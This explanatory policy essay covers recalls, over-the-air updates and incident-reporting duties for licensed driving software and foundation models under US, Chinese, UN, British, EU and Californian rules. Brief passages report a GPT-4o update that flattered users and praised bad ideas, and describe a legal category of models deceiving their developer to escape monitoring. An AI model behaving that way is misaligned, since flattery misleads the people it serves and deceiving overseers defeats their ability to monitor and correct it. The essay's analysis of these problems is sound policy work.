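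A company can't avoid a recall by calling the repair an ordinary update. In 2021 Tesla sent out software to help its cars recognise emergency vehicle lights, after several of them had hit vehicles parked at emergency scenes. NHTSA, the US road safety regulator, asked why Tesla hadn't filed a recall. If companies could repair safety defects quietly, owners who postponed the update wouldn't know they were driving a dangerous car, and the regulator would have less evidence of a pattern.

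### China's rules of 2025

In February 2025, China's industry ministry and market regulator issued a joint notice on approvals, recalls and online updates for connected cars. Carmakers must file their updates with the ministry. If an update changes the technical parameters that the ministry approved, the carmaker must first get the approval changed. An update that involves automated driving needs the ministry's permission before release. If a carmaker uses an update to remove a defect, it must also file a recall with the market regulator.

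In September 2025, Xiaomi, a phone company that also makes cars, recalled 116,887 of its SU7 cars because their Level 2 motorway system might fail to recognise, warn about or deal with some extreme situations. Xiaomi repaired the cars with an online update rather than in a garage, but the regulator still treated the repair as a recall. Three people had died that March when an SU7 crashed shortly after its driver took over from the system.

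In August 2025 the two authorities proposed stricter rules that would stop carmakers from sending customers versions they hadn't adequately tested and from using updates to conceal defects.

These rules mostly apply to the carmaker. If XPeng found a flaw in the software it supplies for Volkswagen's cars in China, the Volkswagen company that makes them would normally have to handle the filing. That company would be explaining a change XPeng had written, so it would need XPeng's test results to file anything useful.

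### Who has to recall the car

In the United States, the number of carmakers using a defective part affects who must report it, but each carmaker is responsible for the defect in its own vehicles either way. NHTSA's *Defect and Noncompliance Responsibility and Reports* (2018) contains the rules for each step:

| Duty | Software in one carmaker's vehicles | Software in several carmakers' vehicles |
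|---|---|---|
| Report the defect to NHTSA | Either company, for both | Supplier for the software, and each carmaker for its own vehicles |
| Take responsibility for the defect in the vehicles | Carmaker | Each carmaker, for its own vehicles |
| Send quarterly progress reports | Either company, for both | Whichever company is running the recall |

The table assumes that the software was in the car when the first customer received it, since the position of later updates is unsettled.

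A company must report to NHTSA within five working days of deciding that a defect affects safety. It must describe the defect, estimate how many vehicles have it, set out the events that led to the decision and explain how it will provide a repair. A carmaker must also name the maker or supplier of the defective component, and a supplier must name every manufacturer that bought it for new vehicles or equipment, so NHTSA can use one company's report to identify the others.

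NHTSA applied the rules in a letter about a defective fan whose manufacturer refused to report the defect. It said the carmakers that had installed the fan would be responsible for recalling and repairing it. If the defect were in licensed software, a carmaker would need its supplier to write the fix.

If the supplier went bankrupt, the carmaker would still have the duty. The carmaker could prepare by having the supplier deposit its code with a third party, which would release it if the supplier failed. With a neural network, the carmaker would also need the training data and people who knew how to use it.

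### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo's recall in December 2025 shows how recalls work when one company controls nearly everything. Its robotaxis had been passing school buses that had stopped with their red lights flashing to let children on or off. NHTSA opened an investigation in October, after a video from Atlanta showed a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus. The school district in Austin, Texas, counted 19 violations by late November.

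Waymo changed its software before it filed a recall for 3,067 of its driving systems, so the recall mostly recorded a repair that Waymo had already installed. All the systems had received the repair by 17 November. The recall covered Waymo's driving system rather than the Jaguar cars that carried it, so Jaguar didn't have to write, test or send out anything.

The repair wasn't good enough. Austin's school district reported more violations after the recall, and in January 2026 the NTSB opened its own investigation. Waymo had refused the district's request to keep its cars off the roads near schools while children were arriving and leaving. Waymo controlled the software, the cars and the service and still misjudged whether the problem was solved, so fast repairs help only if somebody outside the company can check them.

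If Waymo had licensed the same software to three carmakers, the supplier would have written the repair once, but each carmaker would have had to test it, send it out and file its own report. The repair might have reached one brand's cars weeks later than another's, leaving children near those cars at risk for longer.

### One defect in several brands

When several carmakers use the same software, a fault in it can reach all their customers on the same day. The closest precedent is the Takata airbag, which could explode and throw metal fragments at people in the car. More than a dozen carmakers had installed Takata's airbags, and the American recalls eventually covered about 67 million of them. Replacements ran short, so NHTSA had to decide which cars should get them first.

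Software can't run short in that way. Testing is more likely to cause delays, because a repair that works in one brand may fail in another with different sensors or brakes. The supplier then has to choose whether to release the repair to each brand as soon as it is ready or wait until every carmaker has finished. For an ordinary driving fault, there's little reason to make the drivers of one brand wait for another. There's more reason to wait with a security flaw, because the first repair could show attackers how to reach the cars that haven't received it.

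Sharing software makes rare faults easier to find. Suppose five carmakers each have 100,000 cars with the same system. The system drives each car 40 km a day and makes a certain dangerous mistake once every 10 million km, so each carmaker's fleet makes the mistake once every two and a half days. If engineers need five examples to recognise the pattern, a carmaker that looks only at its own cars needs twelve and a half days, during which the five fleets make about 25 mistakes. A supplier that receives recordings from all five fleets could recognise the pattern in two and a half days, after five mistakes.

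Carmakers may not want to share those recordings, because they compete with each other and sometimes with the supplier. A licence could instead let the supplier receive only the moments just before a crash or a hard stop, with the location removed. Even then, the supplier would not have received the recording of the lorry crash unless the carmaker's systems, rather than the supplier's software, chose which moments to send.

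### When a model changes under an app

Suppliers of foundation models usually release new versions without waiting for each app maker to test them, but an app maker may have some choice about when to switch. Many suppliers offer "pinned" versions, which don't change and typically have a date in their name, alongside a general name that always leads to the latest model. The clinic's software firm used a general name. If it had pinned the old version, the app would have kept asking for missing units until the firm decided to switch.

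An unannounced change can break an app even if the new model is just as capable. Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-4. On one set of programming problems, the share of answers that ran without editing fell from 52% to 10%. Much of the fall came from formatting marks that the newer version put around its code. A person would have ignored these marks, but they would have broken an app that ran the answers automatically.

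A pinned model version can still behave differently over time because the supplier controls the servers and software that run it. In August and September 2025, three bugs in that software made some of Anthropic's models give worse answers. In the worst hour, one bug affected 16% of requests to Claude Sonnet 4, although the model itself hadn't changed. App makers therefore need to repeat their tests regularly, even on a pinned version.

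A pinned version also keeps its old faults, just as holding back an update leaves a known flaw in cars. Suppliers eventually retire old models because they are expensive to run. Anthropic promises at least 60 days' notice before it retires a publicly released model. That might be enough time for a firm that uses the model to write advertisements, but not for a medical device maker that has to repeat its tests and perhaps ask a regulator to approve the change.

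Suppliers can also misjudge a release after careful testing. In April 2025 OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, and users found that it flattered them and praised bad ideas. The update had done well in OpenAI's usual evaluations and in a trial with a small share of users. Some expert testers had said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery. It began withdrawing the update on 28 April, three days after completing the release, and the withdrawal took about a day.

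The trial failed partly because OpenAI was measuring whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. A staged release of the clinic's new model could have failed the same way, because nurses might well have preferred an app that gave a dose at once to one that kept asking about units.

OpenAI's update was for ChatGPT, so an app that used a pinned version of GPT-4o would have kept its old behaviour. An app maker that follows the newest model gets improvements sooner, but must rely on the supplier to notice and reverse a bad update.

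### Losing access to a model

The supplier can also cut off an app maker. In June 2025 the coding tool Windsurf said that Anthropic had given it less than five days' notice before removing nearly all of its direct access to several Claude models. News organisations had reported that OpenAI, Anthropic's competitor, planned to buy Windsurf. Windsurf's users could still reach the models in other ways, but the company had to find capacity elsewhere.

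A supplier needs some power to cut access, for example if a customer is using its model to harm people. If a coding tool loses access at a few days' notice, the problem is mainly commercial, but a sudden loss of access for a dosing app could be dangerous if clinics no longer had another way to work.

The software firm could keep a second supplier's model as a backup, but it would have to test the whole app again with that model and repeat the tests whenever either model changed. For a small firm, it may be safer to have the app stop and tell the nurse to calculate the dose by hand, if the clinic still has someone who knows how. The contract could help by requiring longer notice, except in an emergency.

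### Open weights after a withdrawal

An app maker that uses open weights avoids forced changes and sudden loss of access, but the developer can't withdraw a dangerous version either.

In April 2024 a team of Microsoft researchers published a model called WizardLM-2, then took it down about a day later because they had forgotten a required test for toxic answers. People had already downloaded it, and some put copies back online. Microsoft had no practical way to remove the copies other people had.

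Model-sharing sites and cloud companies can remove the copies they host. For copies hosted elsewhere, a warning from the developer helps only integrators that know which model each of their products contains. Regulators can still act against the finished product. If the dosing app ran on a faulty open model, the FDA could seek a recall of the app, but the same weights would keep running in other products that the agency doesn't regulate.

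## Who must report an incident, and who knows about it

Somebody has to notice a fault before anyone can recall a car or withdraw a model. An injured person usually complains first to the operator or whoever was using the product. The integrator holds the vehicle's recording or the app's logs. The supplier may have neither, but it may be the only company that could recognise the same mistake in several customers' products. In the clinic case, the clinic knows that a child is ill, and the software firm has a record of the 308 milligrams. The supplier could search its logs for every other request with a missing unit, if someone told it to do so before it deleted them.

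Reporting rules depend on what counts as an incident. An incident ordinarily means an event in which a product causes or contributes to harm. A near miss is an event that could easily have caused harm but didn't. Suppose that two days before the lorry crash, another customer looked up from his phone and braked just in time to avoid a stopped van. He might have told nobody about this near miss. A defect trend is a series of similar events that suggests a common cause.

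A trend can be serious even if most of the events in it are minor. In July 2026, the head of NHTSA said that self-driving companies must quickly address a "clear pattern" of their cars interfering with emergency vehicles (Claims Journal, *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says*, 2026). A robotaxi can block a fire engine without touching it, and a reporting rule that covers only collisions would not capture that.

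### NHTSA's standing order on crashes

Before 2021, some manufacturers sent NHTSA quarterly reports on deaths and injuries, but only when someone had alleged a defect. The reports didn't identify which vehicles had automated driving or Level 2 systems. NHTSA therefore issued a standing order requiring prompt reports of individual crashes. The current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect on 16 June 2025.

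The order applies only to the vehicle makers, driving-system makers and operators of automated vehicles that NHTSA has named and served with it. The attached list includes carmakers such as Mercedes, Nissan and Volkswagen, and suppliers such as Mobileye, Nvidia, Wayve and XPeng's American company. It doesn't include Uber or Lyft. If Uber owned an American fleet that ran Wayve's software, Wayve would have to report the fleet's crashes, but Uber wouldn't until NHTSA served it with the order.

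A supplier's duty covers every vehicle that contains its software, whatever the brand. The crash must happen on a public road, and the system must have been on at some point in the 30 seconds before it. This prevents a company from leaving out a crash because the system handed control back a moment before impact. The result of the crash then determines the deadline:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving (Levels 3 to 5) | Driver assistance (Level 2) |
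|---|---|---|
| Someone dies or goes to hospital, an airbag inflates, or a vehicle hits a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | Five days | Five days |
| A vehicle has to be towed away | Five days | No report |
| Property damage likely to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the following month | No report |
| Less damage, but the automated car was the only vehicle involved or hit something | 15th of the following month | No report |

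The five calendar days start when the company receives "notice" of the crash, which can come from any source, including a news story, a customer's complaint or a lawsuit. The company must report without waiting to verify the facts. If it later learns something important, it must update its five-day report by the 15th of the following month. A company that doesn't comply risks a penalty of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

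Both people injured in the lorry crash would presumably go to hospital, so the carmaker would have to report the crash within five days of learning about it. It wouldn't have to report the near miss with the van, or the earlier complaints about braking under bridges unless they involved a crash. The carmaker would still have to report a safety defect once it had identified one, but the order wouldn't require it to tell NHTSA about the earlier events, which might have helped the agency spot the defect itself.

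Companies used to have one day to report the most serious crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* (2026) explains that this forced them to keep staff available at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. Most companies also contacted NHTSA directly after a particularly noteworthy crash. Extending the deadline therefore seems to have done little harm.

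### When one report is enough

Before the 2025 changes, earlier versions of the order, including NHTSA's *Second Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2023), could require a supplier, a carmaker and an operator each to report the same crash. Now each must either report it or make sure another appropriate company on the list has done so. One report is enough unless another company has notice of "materially different information".

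This works well when one company controls nearly everything. In July 2026 an SUV struck a Waymo car built by Zeekr in Las Vegas, and both people in the SUV went to hospital. Waymo reported the crash, according to The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Zeekr Rt) was involved in a crash*. Zeekr isn't on the 2025 list, but a second report from it would probably have added very little, since Waymo wrote the driving software and ran the car.

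For the lorry crash, the carmaker's report would normally be enough. The supplier might have no notice of the crash, because its software marked no clip and the order doesn't require the carmaker to tell it. If the supplier learned about the crash solely from the carmaker's report to NHTSA, that would count as notice only if the supplier had something materially different to add. It probably would, because it knows that the update gave less weight to radar echoes. The supplier might argue that this is information about its software rather than about the crash, and the order doesn't clearly settle the point.

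The old rule had the same weakness, since a supplier that hadn't heard of a crash couldn't report it. But NHTSA says both the developer and the carmaker were likely to hear of some crashes because of their commercial relationship. The old rule gave a supplier in that position a reason to examine the crash and file its own account. Now the supplier need only confirm that the carmaker has filed a report.

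NHTSA found that duplicate reports had "little investigative value" and sometimes caused confusion when staff couldn't tell that two reports described the same crash. NHTSA had received thousands of reports, so this is good evidence that most duplicates weren't useful. It is weaker evidence about licensed software, because much of the American experience comes from companies such as Tesla and Waymo that write their own software, and because the value of a supplier's report depends on whether the form requires information only the supplier has.

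The reduction in paperwork is modest. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that the order now takes companies 19,208 hours a year, down from 31,319. Ending duplicate reports accounts for only part of this, because NHTSA also dropped monthly reports from companies with nothing to report and narrowed the range of crashes they must report.

NHTSA's figures also provide a rough upper limit on the extra work of bringing back a second report. The agency expects about 3,704 five-day reports a year on Level 2 crashes and 2,810 on automated driving, and it allows two hours for each. If a second company reported all 6,514 crashes, that would add about 13,000 hours a year, or around 120 hours for each of the 106 companies on the list. The true figure would be much lower, because many of the crashes involve no separate supplier.

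A supplier wouldn't need to repeat the facts of the crash. It could state which other vehicles run the same version of its software and what the last update changed. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the agency's page for the published data, explains that a shared number already links reports about the same incident where the details allow it. Using that number in a short supplement should avoid most of the confusion.

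### What the crash data leave out

Companies can report to NHTSA only the crashes they know about. A robotaxi usually has many sensors and sends its data back to the company running it. Level 2 cars mostly belong to private owners, and some record little about whether the driver-assistance system was on. The manufacturer may not learn of a crash unless the owner gets in touch, and the owner may not mention the system.

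A carmaker with good data connections can therefore look worse than one with poor ones. Suppose two carmakers each have 100 reportable crashes in a year. One learns of 95 through its cars' data connections, and the other learns of 20 through complaints. The published figures would make the first carmaker's system look nearly five times as dangerous. With licensed software, the same supplier's system might even appear safe in one brand and dangerous in another.

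The totals also don't show how far the cars drove. A company that doubles its fleet will probably report more crashes even if its software improves. NHTSA refused to add mileage to the reports, saying the order is an early-warning mechanism and isn't designed for "apples-to-apples" comparisons. The agency can ask for mileage once it opens an investigation. This approach is reasonable for finding individual defects, but the public can easily misread the totals.

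Comparisons between automated driving and Level 2 systems are especially misleading. Level 2 systems are in millions of cars, yet NHTSA expects more reports a year on automated driving (5,425) than on Level 2 (3,704), mainly because companies must also report minor crashes involving automated driving. Level 2 has more five-day reports. In earlier data, companies also sometimes reported a crash under the wrong kind of system.

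Even the initial reports differ in quality. NHTSA expects companies to update 9% of their five-day reports on Level 2 crashes and 4% of those on automated driving crashes. Companies must report new information they receive but don't have to look for it.

NHTSA publishes the reports every month, so in principle a supplier could search them for crashes involving its own software. But companies can ask NHTSA to withhold the version of the driving system, whether the car was within its operational design domain, and the written account of the crash. A supplier or outside researcher would most need these details to tell whether two brands had the same fault.

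NHTSA has also declined to collect reports of near misses, because this would add to the burden on companies. The concern is reasonable, since an automated system brakes for other road users all day and somebody would have to decide which events were alarming enough to report. But the near miss with the van would have been the only advance warning that the lorry update was dangerous. A narrower rule could cover cases where the driver of a Level 3 car had to brake hard for an obstacle the system had ignored.

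### The order's renewal in 2026

The order lasts three years from its issue in April 2025. NHTSA also needs approval from the Office of Management and Budget, the White House office that reviews federal paperwork, which last gave a three-year approval in March 2023. In May 2026, NHTSA applied to reinstate that approval for three years, with the shorter requirements of the 2025 order.

An American company doesn't have to answer a federal request for information that lacks a valid approval number, so a gap in the approval could give it an excuse not to report. Companies have kept reporting, however. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces Waymo's report on a collision in Los Angeles in September 2026.

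Most commenters on the renewal supported it, though many wanted changes. The Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the carmakers' association, asked for five business days instead of five calendar days. Others wanted independent checks of the reports. NHTSA rejected both ideas, saying that such checks would delay information it needs while the evidence is fresh.

NHTSA plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation. It first intended to propose one in November 2025, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA to Propose Rule Codifying Crash Reporting Requirements for Automated Driving*, but was still planning the proposal in May 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act would also create a national repository of crash data if Congress passed it. NHTSA's proposal would be a good opportunity to reconsider what suppliers should report, since anyone can comment on a proposed rule.

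### Reports under the United Nations rules

Under type approval, the carmaker reports to the authority that approved its car. The current rules for the Level 3 system in the lorry crash are in UN Regulation 157, which requires the manufacturer to monitor safety-relevant incidents and report critical ones. The authority might not share the report widely, even though other countries accept its approval.

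An April 2026 proposal would change that. As GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026) summarises it, the manufacturer would report critical incidents to the authority that granted the approval, which would then have 14 days to upload the information, in English, to a secure database called DETA. If Germany had approved the car in the lorry crash, the Japanese authority could learn of the crash without waiting for the carmaker to report again. The supplier would still have to learn of it from the carmaker.

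UN Regulation 185, the broader regulation due to take effect in January 2027, puts more emphasis on what happens after sale. Connected Automated Driving describes a system of "in-service monitoring and reporting" in which the manufacturer must report critical and significant occurrences. An "occurrence" can include more than crashes. The UN's earlier guidelines for automated driving envisaged that manufacturers would give quick notice of a critical occurrence, send a fuller report after looking into it, and report regularly on the whole fleet. Regular fleet data would help with the mileage problem in the American figures, because an authority could compare the number of occurrences with the distance driven.

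What gets reported will depend largely on the thresholds. According to GlobalAutoRegs, the draft guidance for the regulation defines when an occurrence is critical and contains reporting templates. If the threshold were an injury, the near miss with the van would probably stay out of the urgent reports. If every hard stop qualified, authorities might receive more reports than they could read.

In May, the European Commission proposed that manufacturers should analyse every occurrence but needn't always find something to correct, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* (2026). They could also close a case without making every correction they had identified. This makes sense for freak events and for corrections that would create worse dangers than they removed. But when the software is licensed, the carmaker can't judge whether a correction is worthwhile without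 asking the supplier, which may know of the same occurrence in another brand.

Level 2 systems have their own regulation, UNECE's *UN Regulation No 171* (2024), which also has a chapter on monitoring systems in use. Safety data from an assistance system licensed to several European brands could therefore be spread across several carmakers' files, with no single authority holding all of it.

### Britain's planned duties and inspectors

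Britain's Automated Vehicles Act lets the government require the authorised self-driving entity, the company responsible for how a car drives, to collect and share information about its cars. The government has yet to specify in regulations which events companies must report and how quickly.

Under the Act, the entity or a licensed operator can commit a crime by giving the government false or misleading safety information, or by withholding information it was required to give. The penalties are heavier if somebody dies or is seriously injured as a result. If the carmaker in the lorry crash were the entity, the offence would cover what the carmaker told the government, but it wouldn't normally cover what the supplier left out of its notes to the carmaker.

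The Act also creates inspectors to investigate incidents involving authorised vehicles. Like air accident investigators, they try to find out what happened and reduce the risk of a repeat, without deciding who was to blame. They can require people to provide evidence, so they could question the supplier of licensed software even if the carmaker was the entity. An inspector looking into the lorry crash could compare the supplier's notes on the update with the carmaker's recording.

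Inspectors will be able to examine only some incidents in that depth. The government must also monitor how authorised vehicles perform in general, and the Act lets it obtain reports from the police and local authorities. These reports don't depend on either company, but a police officer at the roadside is unlikely to know whose software was in the car.

### Serious incidents under the EU's AI Act

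Article 73 of the AI Act sets the main European reporting duty for AI outside vehicles. The provider of a high-risk system must report a serious incident to the authority of the country where it happened. An incident is serious if the system directly or indirectly leads to a death or to serious harm to someone's health, property or the environment. Serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure also counts, as does a breach of the laws that protect fundamental rights.

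The provider must report an incident once it has established that the system caused it, or reasonably may have caused it. The deadline is normally 15 days after the provider becomes aware of the incident, but ten days for a death and two for a widespread breach of the law or disruption of infrastructure. The provider can send an incomplete report first. It must then investigate, and it must tell the authority before altering the system in a way that could affect the search for causes. That last duty would be hard to meet if a supplier could replace the underlying model at any moment.

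A deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately tell the provider and then the authorities. In practice, these duties will start at the same time as the Act's other high-risk duties, in December 2027 or August 2028. They won't cover driving software.

Under Article 73, if a high-risk system is a medical device, the provider reports only breaches of fundamental rights. Physical injuries are reported under medical device law instead, so that the same injury isn't reported twice. In the clinic case, the software firm would have at most ten days to report an unexpected and serious decline in a patient's health after learning of it.

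Medical device law also contains one of the few duties to report trends. A manufacturer must report a statistically significant increase in less serious incidents if it could change the balance between the device's benefits and risks. If nurses caught more wrong doses from the app over time, the firm might have to report the increase before any patient suffered serious harm. But each firm counts only the incidents involving its own device. Ten firms that used the same model could each see two or three wrong doses, too few to be significant, even if the total across all ten was alarming.

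### Reports by the supplier of a model

If a foundation model poses systemic risk under EU law, Article 55 requires the supplier itself to track serious incidents and report relevant information about them to the AI Office without undue delay. This duty is already in force.

The EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which suppliers can choose to sign, sets specific deadlines for reporting without "undue delay". A signatory sends its first report within 2 days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death and 15 days for serious harm to health. It updates the AI Office at least every four weeks until the incident is resolved, and sends a final report within 60 days after that. A supplier that hasn't signed must meet Article 55 in some other way.

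These limits start when the supplier becomes aware that its model was involved. If the model in the clinic case posed systemic risk, the child's kidney damage would arguably be serious enough to report, even though a mistake about pounds and kilograms isn't a systemic risk. But the supplier would have nothing to report unless someone told it about the injury. Under the code, signatories should look for incidents in sources such as news stories and make it easier for app makers and users to report to them. The code can't make the clinic or the software firm report to the supplier.

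California's frontier AI law, SB 53, requires developers of the largest models to report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours. The office also accepts reports from the public, and from January 2027 it must publish an anonymised summary each year.

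The law defines these incidents narrowly. They include harm from a catastrophic risk, and death or bodily injury resulting from stolen model weights or from a developer losing control of its model. They also include a model deceiving its developer to escape monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. A wrong dose from a model that is working normally fits none of these categories. OpenAI's escaped agents might have had to qualify under a category other than loss of control, which requires death or bodily injury.

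New York's RAISE Act follows California's approach but, from January, gives large developers 72 hours to report after they determine that an incident has occurred. The shorter deadline should help in an emergency, but it doesn't help the child in the clinic case, where the obstacle is the definition of an incident.

### Harm that only the clinic sees

All of these duties depend on somebody connecting the injury with the AI. The clinic might think the infection damaged the child's kidneys, or that the nurse misread the dose. If nobody suspects the app, the software firm receives no complaint and none of its deadlines starts. The supplier's logs contain the model's answer but nothing to distinguish it from thousands of harmless ones.

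American device rules address the first gap by requiring hospitals and some other facilities to report. If a device may have contributed to a serious injury, the facility has ten working days to tell the manufacturer. But doctors' offices are exempt, so whether the manufacturer hears about the injury may depend on what kind of clinic treated the child. The manufacturer normally has 30 days to report to the FDA, or five working days if it must act to prevent an unreasonable risk of substantial harm.

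The table shows who would report each accident if the people involved recognised what had happened. It assumes that the dosing app is a medical device.

| Accident and rules | Who reports | To whom | Deadline | Must anyone tell the AI supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lorry crash, United States | Carmaker, or supplier if it has notice and nobody else has reported | NHTSA | Five days after notice | No |
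| Lorry crash, UN Regulation 157 with the proposed change | Carmaker | Authority that approved the car | Authority must share the report within 14 days of receiving it | No |
| Lorry crash, Britain's planned scheme | Authorised entity | Government | Not yet set | Only in so far as the supplier is the entity or its contract requires it |
| Overdose, EU device law | Software firm | National device authority | Ten days after learning of the injury | No |
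| Overdose, EU AI Act from August 2028 | Clinic | Software firm, then authorities | Immediately | No |
| Overdose, EU duty on models with systemic risk | Model supplier | AI Office | 15 days after learning of the model's role, under the code | No, although the supplier can't report without knowing |
| Overdose, United States | Clinic, unless exempt; then software firm | Software firm; then FDA | Ten working days; then usually 30 days | No |
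| Overdose, California and New York AI laws | Nobody | Nobody | None | No |

The last column is the most worrying. A regulator that receives a report can contact the supplier, and a careful integrator would do so anyway. But an integrator facing a lawsuit may hesitate to describe its product's failure in writing. A small software firm might also report to the device authority, add a check for missing units and do nothing more. The supplier's other customers would then keep sending weights without units to the same model.

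### Putting notice in the contract

The simplest remedy is a contract that requires the integrator to tell the supplier about any incident it reports to a regulator, at the same time and with the relevant recording. The supplier would then have to check whether other customers face the same danger and warn them without naming the integrator. In the case of the lorry crash, the engineers who wrote the update would have the recording within days. The carmaker would have very little extra work, because it has to prepare the report anyway.

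The contract should also cover some near misses. Suppose apps built on one model display 1,000 doses with the wrong unit in a year. Nurses catch 980 of them, and of the 20 that reach patients, one causes a serious injury. Rules on serious incidents would produce at most one report about a mistake the model had made 1,000 times. If app makers passed on even a tenth of the mistakes that nurses caught, the supplier would receive 98 examples, probably starting well before the injury.

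Some suppliers might prefer a contract that sends them as little of this information as possible, because once a supplier knows of a fault, an injured person can more easily prove that it was careless in not acting. Under NHTSA's order, a supplier that studies the carmaker's recording may also acquire "materially different information" and have to file its own report. Regulators could counter this preference by requiring every licence for driving software to provide for notice to the supplier, just as they already require carmakers to have safety-management arrangements with their suppliers.

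The AI Act's rule on written agreements covers the help that a supplier gives the maker of a high-risk app, but it doesn't set out an equivalent duty for the app maker to report incidents to the model's supplier. The two companies could easily add one to the agreement, but a large supplier that uses standard terms would have to provide somewhere to send the reports and someone to read them. A supplier with thousands of customers would also get many complaints about answers that were merely unhelpful.

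Notice clauses work less well for open models, because the developer's only contract with the app maker may be a licence. The developer can still publish an address for reports, but it can't make anyone use it.

### Shared incident databases

A database can connect companies that have no contract with each other. Public collections of AI incidents already exist, including the AI Incident Database, maintained with help from volunteers and researchers, and a monitor run by the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries. Both rely heavily on news coverage, so they are useful for studying scandals and deaths that reach the press, but an overdose at a clinic may stay in confidential medical records. News stories also seldom identify the model inside an app, let alone its version.

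Aviation has a better system for near misses. Since 1976 NASA, the American space agency, has collected confidential reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the aviation regulator. NASA can't punish the people who report, and it removes their names before sharing what it learns. The regulator generally doesn't penalise someone for an accidental breach if they reported it within ten days. This gives people who would otherwise keep quiet a reason to report.

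The car industry has a smaller precedent in PARTS, a partnership in which carmakers share driver-assistance data with NHTSA. MITRE, an independent non-profit, holds and analyses the data, so the carmakers don't have to show them to one another. A similar body could receive reports of near misses involving licensed driving software. It would need the carmaker's account of the event and the supplier's exact software version. It could then warn every company using that version without naming it publicly.

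For foundation models, the hardest part would be getting the first report. A nurse who spots a wrong dose is unlikely to fill in a form for a database she has never heard of. She could much more easily press a button in the dosing app marked "this dose looks wrong". The button could send the model's name and version, the question and the answer to the software firm. The firm would remove anything that identified the patient and pass the rest to the supplier and the database. In the clinic case, the app would also need to record the weight exactly as it received it, without a unit, because a report that said "44 kg" would hide the mistake.
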